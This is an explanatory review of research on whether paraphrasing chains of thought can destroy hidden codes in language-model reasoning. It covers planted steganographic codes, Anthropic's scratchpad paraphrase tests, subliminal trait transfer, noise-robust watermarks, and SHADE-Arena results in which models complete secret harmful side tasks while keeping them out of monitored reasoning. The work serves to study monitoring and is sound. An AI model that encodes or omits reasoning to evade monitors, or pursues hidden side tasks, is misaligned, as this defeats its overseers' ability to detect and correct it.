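| Wording, code A | 100 | 84 | 38 |
| Wording, code B | 100 | 50 | 52 |
| Content, code A | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Content, code B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The mild paraphraser reliably removed only one code. Its prompt, adapted from one for mathematical reasoning, required it to keep the exact structure of the text, which probably explains why the layout codes survived. The aggressive paraphraser was instructed to disrupt every possible hidden channel, and it weakened all the layout and wording codes. It barely affected the codes in the content, although more than two thirds of the word pairs in its output were new.

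Accuracies between 50 and 70 percent are hard to interpret, since the model might be using the visible financial facts. The 38 percent result is stranger because it is worse than guessing. A receiver that detected this could reverse its decisions and be right 62 percent of the time. The paraphraser may have tended to replace one code word with its counterpart, much like the one-to-one swap of wordings that preserves the whole payload.

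Aggressive rewriting also damaged the summaries. A language model compared sampled paraphrases with the originals and classified 16 percent of the aggressive ones as failing to preserve the content, compared with 3 percent of the mild ones. One paraphrase changed annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly expenses of the same amount. Others replaced exact figures with vague descriptions or changed "12 years" to "a decade and a half".

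These errors pushed decisions toward approving loans. When the researchers paraphrased 2,000 summaries that contained no code, a separately trained model's overall accuracy fell only from 69 to 66 percent. But its accuracy rose from 71 to 74 percent on applications it should have accepted and fell from 67 to 59 percent on those it should have rejected, because vague wording had removed warning signs such as high expenses. A small drop in average accuracy can therefore hide a larger shift in one direction.

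Performance may drop after paraphrasing because the paraphraser removed useful facts, not because it removed a hidden code. This complicates any test that uses the size of the drop to look for hidden codes, including tests that train new models on paraphrased reasoning.

### How learned codes might differ

Planted codes may be better than any code a model would learn. Roger and Greenblatt point out that their programs could run long calculations that a model might not manage internally. The sender and decoder could also agree on a scheme and share secret settings in advance, and people can spend hundreds of hours refining a code. Anwar and colleagues note that they trained their codes on clean examples, whereas a code that emerges from reinforcement learning (training by reward) may be noisier and easier to disrupt.

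Learned codes could be better than planted ones. With long training, a model might find regularities in language that people have not noticed, or combine several weak signals in layout, wording and content. An upper estimate based on codes people can devise would then be too low, and a test with planted codes would not reveal the error.

A planted payload is a random string, so the decoder can recover it only from the text. A model reading its own reasoning also has the question, and may need hidden information for only a few uncertain steps. The same 2 bits could therefore help the model more than they would help a decoder trying to recover 30 random bits.

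Finally, the sender in these tests does not adapt to the paraphraser. Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *Despite Instructions* that paraphrasing disrupted a code two models had already developed, but that pairs of models whose messages were paraphrased from the first exchange still learned to communicate.

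## Language models as trained: does the exact wording carry anything?

Tests with planted codes measure what a paraphraser can remove, but they can't show whether ordinary training produces a code. To find out, researchers take a model with no planted code, alter the wording of its chain of thought and check whether its answers get worse. They can only compare accuracy, because without a known payload they can't count the bits that survive.

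### Short chains of thought in 2023

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a chatbot with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question the chatbot wrote 100 chains of thought, which averaged four sentences. A language model then reworded the first sentence of each chain, the first two, and so on. The researchers did not show it the question, to keep it from steering the text towards the right answer. The chatbot continued from each reworded beginning and chose an answer. The researchers did not reword whole chains because the last sentences almost always state the answer, which a paraphrase would repeat.

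Accuracy hardly changed on almost all the tests, however many sentences the paraphraser had reworded. Lanham and colleagues concluded that the exact phrasing was unlikely to explain why reasoning helps. The table shows how much reasoning helped, in percent of questions answered correctly.

| Test | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 15.3 |
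| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59 | 63 | 4.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68 | 71 | 3.8 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82 | 84 | 2.7 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88 | 90 | 2.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 1.0 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 0.8 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71 | 66 | −4.7 |

Only AQuA offers a strong test. On the other tasks, the score would have moved by less than five points even if paraphrasing had removed the entire effect of reasoning.

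The rewording was also mild in places. In a published sample about light and sound, one sentence lost only a comma, so a code in its word choice would have survived.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which gave the model extra computation but no content. Accuracy did not improve, so extra computation alone does not explain why reasoning helps either.

### Training on paraphrased scratchpads

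Later models learned through reinforcement learning to write much longer chains of thought, often called scratchpads, and a code could develop during that training. In 2025 Anthropic looked for such a code in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anwar and colleagues credit the method it used to Roger, who had also worked on the planted codes.

The researchers collected 10,000 scratchpads in which an early version of the model had solved a mathematics problem correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, paraphrased each one. The researchers then trained two copies of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet base model, the version from before reinforcement learning. One copy learned to imitate the original scratchpads and the other learned to imitate the paraphrases. Each copy then solved problems from MATH, a standard collection of competition questions, writing all of its own reasoning without a paraphraser.

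If the originals contained a useful code, the first copy could learn it and the second could not, so the second should score lower. Over 1,500 samples the two scored almost the same. Reasoning raised accuracy by more than 50 points, so a code could have contributed far more to accuracy than in 2023.

The paraphraser followed rules that standardized the text, and it chose its words partly at random. Where the original model wrote that it was overcomplicating a problem, the paraphraser substituted a stock phrase saying the attempt was wrong. It sometimes used the same phrase for a correct calculation that the model was only going to check again. The paraphrases therefore distorted the meaning slightly as well as changing the wording, but accuracy still held up.

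The researchers tried several variations:

- In one, the paraphraser worked on each scratchpad in separate chunks, which made the style less consistent. Accuracy was slightly lower. This may mean that chunking destroyed more of a code, but the comparison was also uneven. In the main test the researchers had discarded pairs whose lengths differed by more than a quarter, about a tenth of the total, and they did not do this for the chunks.
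- In another, they trained four weaker base models. All scored much lower than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model, but it made little difference whether they learned from originals or paraphrases.
- They also deleted words at random before training one of the weaker models. Losing 5 percent of the words reduced accuracy slightly, and losing 20 percent reduced it much more.
- Finally, they trained models to answer with an empty scratchpad, or to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. Both did poorly, so the scratchpad's length alone was not what helped.

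Deleting words did about as much harm to the paraphrases as to the originals. If the deletions had done harm by breaking a fragile code that only the originals contained, they should have harmed the originals more. A simpler explanation is that a base model struggles to learn good reasoning from text with missing words.

### How much hidden reasoning could the test have missed?

The paraphraser need not have removed a code completely. Suppose a code contributes E points of accuracy and paraphrasing removes a fraction r of that contribution. The gap g between the two copies is then

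g = r × E, so E = g / r

The researchers judged from samples that paraphrasing had broken at least a fifth of any link between wording and later reasoning. This puts r at 0.2 or more, so the hidden contribution E is at most five times the gap. They put this limit at about 7 points, which implies a gap of about 1.4 points, and compared it with the gain of over 50 points from reasoning as a whole. By the same rule, a gap of 5 points in a future model would allow a hidden contribution of up to 25 points, half of a 50-point gain.

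The limit of 7 points could be too low. If both copies answered about 80 percent of the questions correctly, the gap would have a standard error of about 1.5 points from chance alone. A true gap of 4 points would then be possible, which would raise the limit to about 20. The formula also assumes that damaging a fifth of a code removes a fifth of its benefit, but a code that repeats each hidden bit several times could lose a fifth of its symbols and still work perfectly.

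Another objection is that paraphrases can be too consistent. Suppose the original model always writes an equation after a numbered list and something else after a bulleted one. If the paraphraser always swaps the two list styles, the pattern remains, and the second copy can learn it in its new form. The one-to-one swap in the earlier example with four wordings preserved the whole payload in the same way. Using bullets everywhere or choosing the list style at random would break the pattern. The paraphraser's standard rules pushed it toward the first of these and its random sampling toward the second, but nobody measured how far.

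Anwar and colleagues point out that the copy trained on the originals may also fail to learn a code. The original model could have developed it over a long course of reinforcement learning, and several thousand examples may be too few to teach it to a base model. Both copies would then reason without the code and score the same. Conversely, lost steps or a style that is harder to learn could make the scores differ even if there is no code.

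The task also matters, because mathematics puts little pressure on a model to disguise its reasoning. These scratchpads also had a generous length limit. The result is evidence against the idea that even mild pressure to be brief would push a model from wordy English into a dense private code. It is weaker evidence about models under a tight limit, or about tasks where training penalizes certain thoughts.

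### Paraphrasing while the model reasons

A more direct test would replace each paragraph with a paraphrase as soon as the model finishes it, so that the model continues from the paraphrase instead of its own wording. This resembles the noise that Chu and colleagues added to finished maps, and it has the same weakness, because the receiver may handle unfamiliar input badly.

In Anthropic's exploratory runs, merely asking Claude to divide its reasoning into marked blocks, with no paraphrasing, lowered its accuracy on MATH by 7 percent. A similar drop after paraphrasing would therefore not be evidence of a code hidden in the wording. One possible remedy is to first train the model on its own unaltered reasoning in blocks, so that it adapts to the format, and then start replacing blocks with paraphrases. The strange style of the replacements could still disrupt its reasoning.

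Retraining a base model avoids this difficulty because each copy learns the style it will later write in. But retraining measures how useful a style is to a new model that has learned it, whereas interrupting a model tests the receiver that might be using a code.

### Newer reasoning models

Anthropic has repeated the retraining test on at least two models from 2026 and reported the results in system cards, the documents that accompany its releases. The table shows these results alongside those from the first test.

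| Model | Scratchpads | Paraphraser | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10,000 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | MATH |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11,000 | Claude Sonnet 4 | AIME 2025, a school competition |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 9,000 | Claude Sonnet 4 | An internal collection |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports very similar scores for copies trained on the original scratchpads and copies trained on paraphrases. Anthropic found the same for Claude Mythos Preview. In both cases the scratchpads came from a version before the final model that had already been through most of its reinforcement learning. Anthropic expects any encoded reasoning to emerge gradually, so an earlier version should already show signs of it.

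The Opus 4.6 card also reports that the new paraphraser had improved instructions because the old one, used in the first test, more often repeated large chunks of the text it was supposed to rewrite. Any hidden code in those chunks would have survived paraphrasing in 2025, so the estimate that at least a fifth of the link was broken matters a good deal. The newer results do not depend on the old paraphraser, so they are somewhat stronger evidence.

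The tests still cover only mathematics without tools. A model that works for hours on software has different reasons to hide things and writes a different kind of scratchpad. The paraphraser also lagged further behind the tested model. In 2025 the researchers had already found it hard to get a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to paraphrase long scratchpads at all.

Less has been reported for later models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June, lists several tests of how easily a monitor can follow the model's reasoning, but its contents include no paraphrase test. The June card describes the reasoning text as denser than before, with more jargon, which is when such a test would be most useful. The contents of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, don't include one either. Anwar and colleagues wrote in the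 spring of 2026 that no leading laboratory other than Anthropic had publicly reported a test to rule out encoded reasoning.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model's wording can also carry information that no reader uses at the time. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's writing even though the writing has nothing to do with the trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. Researchers instruct the teacher to love cats, for example, and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They then train the student on those sequences and ask it about animals.

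The student model sometimes shares its teacher's preference for cats. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found this reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

The receiver here is the student model, which acquires the information through the changes that training makes to its weights, not by decoding anything as it reads. This works best when teacher and student derive from the same model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that an instruction such as "love cats" acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's internal activations. This slightly shifts which numbers the teacher generates, and a student trained to generate the same numbers learns a similar vector.

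The information is concentrated in a few tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* reports that Schrodi and colleagues looked for tokens where teachers with different traits would have chosen differently. These tokens were rare, and leaving them out of training mostly stopped the transfer. A paraphraser without the trait would presumably replace many of them in ordinary prose, but it could do little with a list of numbers that must stay unchanged.

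However, the paraphraser can be the source of the trait. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, told a teacher to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase texts on other subjects. Training students on the paraphrases raised their preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. The effect appeared even when the texts expressed dislike of the animal. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) filtered the texts more strictly, reproduced the basic effect for tigers in Llama-3.1-8B, and traced it to a single vector.

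A defender who paraphrases training data therefore has to trust that the paraphraser is accurate and that it won't pass its own biases to the student. A paraphraser unrelated to the student should be safer, because transfer is more likely between models with a shared origin.

The payload is tiny compared with the data that carries it. Picking one favourite from 16 animals takes 4 bits, or 0.0004 bits per example across 10,000 training examples. Even at the 3 bits per kilobyte that got through with planted codes, those 4 bits would fit in under two kilobytes.

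Restricting how much the student can learn does not help either. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tested regularization, a family of methods that keep a model from changing too much in training. It strengthened the transfer of hidden traits, although they had reason to expect it to suppress changes unrelated to the task. Transfer was typically absent when training could change all of the student's weights, but strong when they penalized large changes or used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts how the weights can change. More training data also strengthened it.

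Feng and colleagues suggest that regularization favours simple solutions, which would fit the finding about a single vector. If the student has little freedom to copy the teacher's number choices one by one, adopting the preference behind them is a simple way to reproduce many at once. A narrow bottleneck in the learner can therefore favour the information a defender wants to exclude.

*Subliminal Steering* (2026) notes that the effect does not appear reliably for all traits, models and training choices. But when the researchers gave the teacher its bias by adding a vector directly, the transfer became much more reliable and did not need LoRA. This method could also make the student favour a specific multi-word phrase.

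Other defences do not try to disturb the data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes one that adds the teacher's instruction, such as "love cats", to the student's training examples, which requires the defender to know the trait. Another combines models trained on several datasets, so that a trait present in only a minority of them does not show in the output, though each affected model still acquires it.

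Subliminal learning also complicates the paraphrase tests on scratchpads, because the copies share a base model with the model that wrote the original scratchpads. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* notes that capabilities as well as preferences can pass between models this way. If the copy trained on the originals had scored higher, it might have absorbed some mathematical skill through its weights without learning any code for its own reasoning.

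### Leaving the thought out

A model can also hide its reasoning by not writing it down, which leaves nothing in the text for noise to destroy. Early experiments suggested that models can often do without the written steps. Lanham and colleagues found that the chain of thought changed the model's answer less than 10 percent of the time on three of the science tests. On seven of their eight tests, it changed the answer less often for a 175-billion-parameter model than for a 13-billion-parameter one. Anthropic makes the same reservation about its result for Claude Mythos Preview, since a scratchpad with no encoded content may still omit things a monitor would want to know.

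Tests with secret tasks show such omissions. In SHADE-Arena, a model receives an ordinary job and a harmful side task, and is told to complete both without arousing a monitor's suspicion. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so only 26 percent of the time. Opus 4.6 completed the side task undetected in 18 percent of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning, and in 46 percent when it had a private scratchpad. Letting the monitor read the reasoning made undetected success less likely, but did not force the model to reveal its plan.

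Claude Mythos Preview faced a stronger monitor and succeeded only 4 to 5 percent of the time, but Anthropic observed that its reasoning differed from that of older models. When the older models had more room to think, they mentioned the side task on nearly every attempt, and the monitor caught them. Mythos Preview's reasoning stayed on the ordinary job, so a paraphraser would have produced different sentences about that same job.

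The models in these tests were told to be secretive, but training could in principle produce similar omissions without such instructions. If a penalty for some behaviour also applies to the written reasoning, a model can reduce the penalty by no longer mentioning the behaviour, whether or not the behaviour stops. Anthropic acknowledges that parts of the training of earlier Claude models could in principle have directly penalized unwanted content in the reasoning. It did not use those parts for Opus 4.6, but the model learned from reasoning that earlier models had written. Anthropic lists this among the possible reasons why Opus 4.6 doesn't reliably mention its side tasks.

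## Codes that learn to survive noise

How well noise closes a hidden channel depends on whether the sender, the receiver or both can still adapt to it. If a defender adds noise after training, the code is already fixed, and mild noise may break it, as it did with CycleGAN's maps. If the noise is present during training, the sender and receiver may stop hiding information or find a code that survives. Sometimes the sender is fixed but the receiver keeps learning from the noisy outputs.

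Designers of digital watermarks study all of these cases because they want hidden marks to survive editing. Their goal is the opposite of a defender's, so their results indicate what a learned code can withstand when training rewards survival.

### Training a hidden message through noise

The clearest controlled comparison comes from Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *HiDDeN*. Their encoder hides 30 random bits in a colour photograph of 128 by 128 pixels, and their decoder tries to read the bits from a disturbed copy. The two networks train together to minimize

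bit errors + 0.7 × change to the photograph + 0.001 × detectability

The last term comes from a discriminator, which puts the encoder under much the same pressure as CycleGAN's map generator, although that generator was not explicitly trained to hide information.

Zhu and colleagues trained one pair of networks without disturbance and other pairs with one disturbance each. Dropout restored 70 percent of the pixels to their original values, and "cropout" restored every pixel outside a random square. Cropping kept 3.5 percent of the picture. Other pairs trained with blur or simulated JPEG compression. Another pair trained with all of these disturbances, switching to a different one for each small batch of photographs.

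After cropping or real JPEG compression, the pair trained without noise got only 50 percent of the bits right, no better than guessing. Training with imitation JPEG raised accuracy under real JPEG to 85 percent, so at least 12 bits of information got through. In most tests, the pair trained on all the noise types did nearly as well as the pairs trained on just one. Under cropout, for example, it got 94 percent right, compared with 97 percent for the pair trained only on cropout.

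The imitation was necessary because real JPEG compression rounds numbers, which blocks gradients. Zhu and colleagues instead deleted fine patterns from the image, which lets gradients through. A defender who used a disturbance that blocks gradients to stop a sender from adapting would also block any useful learning that depends on the receiver's results. Developers therefore tend to supply a workaround, as Löhdefink and Fingscheidt did for rounded labels. A sender trained by reinforcement learning could adapt anyway, because that method doesn't need gradients through the disturbance.

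Resisting noise usually required larger changes to the photograph. The table shows the typical change in a pixel's brightness, in levels out of 256, calculated from the published image-quality scores.

| Disturbance during training | Typical change in brightness |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5 |
| Cropout | 1.1 |
| Dropout | 1.9 |
| Blur | 2.4 |
| Cropping | 4.4 |
| Imitation JPEG, two versions | 8.0 and 9.3 |
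| All of them in turn | 5.4 |

The encoder and decoder trained to resist JPEG compression made changes more than five times as large as those made without noise. Those trained on cropout made larger changes to colour, although cropout seems at first to require no larger changes. Zhu and colleagues still describe the altered photographs as visually indistinguishable from the originals. In an image translator, changes of this size might raise the discriminator penalty enough to outweigh the benefit of the hidden code.

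It is harder to tell from these experiments how much payload the encoder gives up to survive noise. In a separate test without noise, the encoder hid 52 bits in each 16-by-16-pixel greyscale patch, and the decoder misread fewer than one bit in 100,000. At that rate, a 128-by-128-pixel picture would hold 3,328 bits, over a hundred times the 30 bits used in the noise tests. But Zhu and colleagues chose both message sizes in advance and did not look for the largest payload that survives each disturbance.

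### Fewer bits, repeated more often

Repeating a hidden bit makes it more likely to survive noise but leaves less room for other bits, as in the earlier example of one bit spread over 100 pixels. Suppose noise flips each copy of a bit 15 percent of the time, independently of the others. If the sender writes each bit three times and the receiver takes a majority vote, the error rate falls to 6 percent, but 30 places can hold only ten different bits. With nine copies, the error rate falls to 0.6 percent, and the same 30 places can hold only three.

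Error-correcting codes protect a message better with less repetition, but they can fail abruptly. Zhu and colleagues estimated that a code that uses half its bits for correction restores the whole message when the decoder misreads up to 5 percent of the bits, but succeeds less than a tenth of the time when the decoder misreads 10 percent.

HiDDeN's design makes repetition easy to learn. The encoder receives the whole message at every pixel position, and the decoder averages across the image, so even a small crop can contain every bit. DIAL's agents instead handled noise by sending larger numbers.

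*What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (Bistroń and Piotrowski, 2026) studies a design without such overlap. It divides a 256-by-256-pixel picture into squares and hides one bit in each, so a larger payload means smaller squares. The networks trained without disturbances. The table shows the share of bits the decoder misread after two changes to the picture.

| Payload in bits | Width of each square in pixels | Rotated by 10 degrees | Cropped to 80% and enlarged |
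|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 32 | 22% | 18% |
| 256 | 16 | 44% | 37% |
| 1,024 | 8 | 49% | 46% |
| 16,384 | 2 | 50% | 50% |

Hiding fewer bits let more information survive the rotation. Based on these average error rates, about 15 bits of the 64-bit payload survived, compared with a quarter of a bit of the 1,024-bit payload.

The size of a disturbance did not reliably predict its effect on the code. Halving the brightness and cropping to half the area changed the picture by almost the same amount in squared error. With the 64-bit payload, the decoder misread 0.01 percent of the bits in the darkened picture and 49 percent in the cropped one. Cropping shifts the squares away from where the decoder reads them, whereas darkening leaves them in place. A defender could therefore use small shifts that users hardly notice. HiDDeN learned to read its message from a random crop, which suggests that the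 defender's advantage would not last if the encoder and decoder were trained with the shifts.

### Disturbances the networks have not met

Adapting to one disturbance can leave a code vulnerable to another. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Shallow Watermarking*, split an image's pixels into two sets and trained versions of the watermarking system HiDDeN with random noise on one set only. They tested the decoders with noise of the same strength on the other set. Decoders with more layers made fewer errors when the noise was on the pixels used for noise in training, but more errors when it was on the other pixels. Two newer watermarking systems, trained with other disturbances but not with blur, misread about 10 and 30 percent of the bits in blurred images.

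A code can also be robust without any training on noise. The same researchers built a decoder with only three layers and random weights, and never trained it. To hide a message, they adjusted each image by gradient descent until the decoder output the right bits. The decoder misread 4 percent of the bits after JPEG compression and almost none after moderate blur.

Increasing the decoder to six layers raised its error rate under JPEG to 40 percent, but the hidden message then needed changes less than a quarter as large. A more sensitive decoder allows a fainter but more fragile code, which may be why CycleGAN's very faint code was fragile. A defender therefore can't assume that every code learned without noise will break as easily as CycleGAN's.

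### When only the receiver keeps learning

Freezing the sender prevents it from strengthening the code, but the receiver may still get better at reading the code. Bistroń and Piotrowski tested this by freezing the encoder for the 64-bit payload and training the decoder further on disturbed pictures. One version of the decoder trained on blur and colour changes, and another on those plus real JPEG compression. The table shows the share of misread bits.

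| Disturbance in the test | No further training | Blur and colour changes | The same plus JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 1.6% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Random black and white pixels | 40% | 7.5% | 45% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 29% | 33% | 40% |

Training on blur and colour changes almost eliminated errors under blur. It also reduced errors from random black and white pixels, which had not appeared in training. Training on JPEG compression, however, made the decoder worse at reading compressed pictures.

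Bistroń and Piotrowski argue that the frozen encoder never learned to place its marks where they would survive compression, so the information was lost before the pictures reached the decoder. That can't be the whole explanation, because the original decoder read the same compressed pictures more accurately. The further-trained decoder must have failed to use information that was still there, and a different decoder or training method might do better. Freezing the encoder helped in this JPEG experiment, but it isn't guaranteed to help in general.

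### Faint signals in long texts

In text, a signal that paraphrasing has nearly destroyed can become detectable again if the receiver has enough of it. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, studied a watermark that uses a secret rule to mark part of the vocabulary as "green" before each new token. The generator then slightly favours green tokens. A detector that knows the rule counts them and computes

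z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Here g is the number of green tokens, T is the length of the text, and γ is the share that would be green by chance. The score z measures how many standard deviations g is above the count expected by chance.

Paraphrasers tend to reuse some phrases from the original, so a small excess usually remains. If the text has 1 + ε times as many green tokens as chance predicts, reaching a score of z takes about

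T = z²(1 − γ) / (γε²)

tokens. With γ at 25 percent and a threshold of 4, a text that is 50 percent green needs 48 tokens. If paraphrasing lowers the share to 30 percent, the detector needs 1,200, and at 27.5 percent it needs 4,800. Halving the excess quadruples the length.

In the experiments, GPT-3.5 and DIPPER rewrote the watermarked texts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured how often the detector scored a random watermarked text above a random unmarked one, where guessing gives 50 percent. The rate stayed above 85 percent with 200 tokens and above 90 percent with 600. They also offered prizes to 14 graduate students for removing the watermark by hand while keeping the meaning. The students did better than the machines, but the detector still detected the watermark after about 800 tokens on average, at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000.

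This kind of watermark conveys only whether the text is marked, which is one bit. A sender could convey more by marking some stretches of text and not others. At 800 tokens per stretch, a 30,000-token chain of thought would carry about 37 bits.

A better detector can recover more of a watermark from the same text. Mansouri, Marvania and Safikhani (2026), in *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text*, put watermarked texts of 1,500 tokens through up to eight rounds of paraphrasing. By the same measure, counting green tokens over the whole text scored 74 percent after one round and 67 percent after eight. A trained detector that looked for places where green tokens cluster scored 88 and 79 percent. The scores rose to 96 and 91 percent when the detector also used further paraphrases of each text to measure how much the local signals varied. A defender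 who had tested only the simple count would have greatly underestimated how much of the watermark survived.

A sender that expects paraphrasing can put the mark in the meaning of sentences. In *AliMark*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 64 candidates for each next sentence and kept one whose meaning best matched eight secret bits. Choosing among 64 candidates can convey at most 6 bits per sentence, so the match was often imperfect. After GPT-3.5 had paraphrased texts based on book passages, the detector recognized 67 percent of them at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. In the same test, a green-token watermark was detected in none of the texts, a much worse result than Kirchenbauer and colleagues found with different models and settings. *PASA* (2026) also reports that marks based on meaning withstand paraphrasing better than marks based on tokens.

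The extra robustness required more computation. Recognition after GPT-3.5's paraphrases fell from 67 to 30 percent when the method was limited to eight candidates per sentence. A model writing a chain of thought normally produces one continuation at a time, so it could not use this method directly, though training might lead it to make similar choices internally.

These watermarks follow human-designed rules, and the sender does not adapt to paraphrasing. The language-model agents that Dineen and colleagues studied could adapt. Paraphrasing cut an established channel's accuracy from 98.8 to 45 percent, but all three pairs of agents that faced paraphrasing from the start learned to communicate.

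### Can the defender stay ahead?

How well frequent changes of noise work depends on whether the sender and receiver learn from them. HiDDeN's mixed training switched the disturbance with every batch, and the networks learned to resist all of the disturbances. The Distortion Agnostic model goes further, adding a network that keeps generating new disturbances meant to defeat the decoder. *Data Hiding with Deep Learning* (2021) reports that this model resisted unfamiliar changes in colour and size better than HiDDeN, but couldn't beat a HiDDeN pair trained for one specific disturbance. According to *A Brief Survey on Deep Learning Based Data Hiding* (2021), the approach improved resistance to noise but lost accuracy under cropping and blur.

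Varied noise during training can therefore work against the defender by producing a more general code. The noise still has some value, because a general code tends to need more visible changes or more repetition. Random relabelling, as Cope and Schoots used it, is harder to adapt to because individual symbols have no fixed meaning.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* suggests switching paraphrasers after training, but for chains of thought this remains only a proposal. In the closest test, Mansouri and colleagues trained their detector on texts paraphrased by a Mistral model and then changed the paraphraser. The table shows how well the detector separated watermarked from unmarked texts.

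| What changed after training | One round | Eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96% | 91% |
| Paraphraser changed to Gemma | 89% | 80% |
| Writer, paraphraser (Qwen2) and type of text all changed | 93% | 88% |

Switching to Gemma weakened the detector, but it still did far better than guessing. Gemma may simply rewrite more thoroughly, since changing everything at once while using Qwen2 as the paraphraser weakened the detector less. The test also adapted only the receiver. If a sender had trained against the first paraphraser, its code might have been more specialized and failed after the switch, or more general and survived it. Both outcomes occurred in the image experiments.

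A defender could also combine several disturbances. The eight rounds of paraphrasing test a simple form of this, and most of the loss came early. The full detector's score fell by only five points between the first round and the eighth, and each extra rewrite could introduce errors of meaning. Training Anthropic's natural language autoencoders with several unrelated paraphrasers is still untested, and HiDDeN's results suggest that the encoder and decoder might learn a code that all of the paraphrasers preserve.

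The defender is in a stronger position when the code is frozen and the defence can still learn. Mansouri and colleagues tested a paraphraser that other researchers had optimized to defeat the green-token count. It reduced detection by that count to near chance, but Mansouri and colleagues' own detector, which the paraphraser had not trained against, still scored above 80 percent. Training a defence against a known receiver may therefore leave information that a different receiver can use. The defender would need to repeat the training whenever the sender or receiver learns something new.

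When agents build a code during conversation, resetting the receiver's memory removes what it has learned. In the experiments by Dineen and colleagues, removing the history reduced accuracy from 98.8 to 26 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. In a simpler version of the task, clearing the history throughout the interaction kept accuracy near chance. After a partial reset that kept only the latest eight exchanges, the receiver was still right about 96 percent of the time. Resets also erase whatever the agent needs to remember for its legitimate work. They cannot remove a code stored in a network's weights, or a convention that two models share before they exchange any messages.
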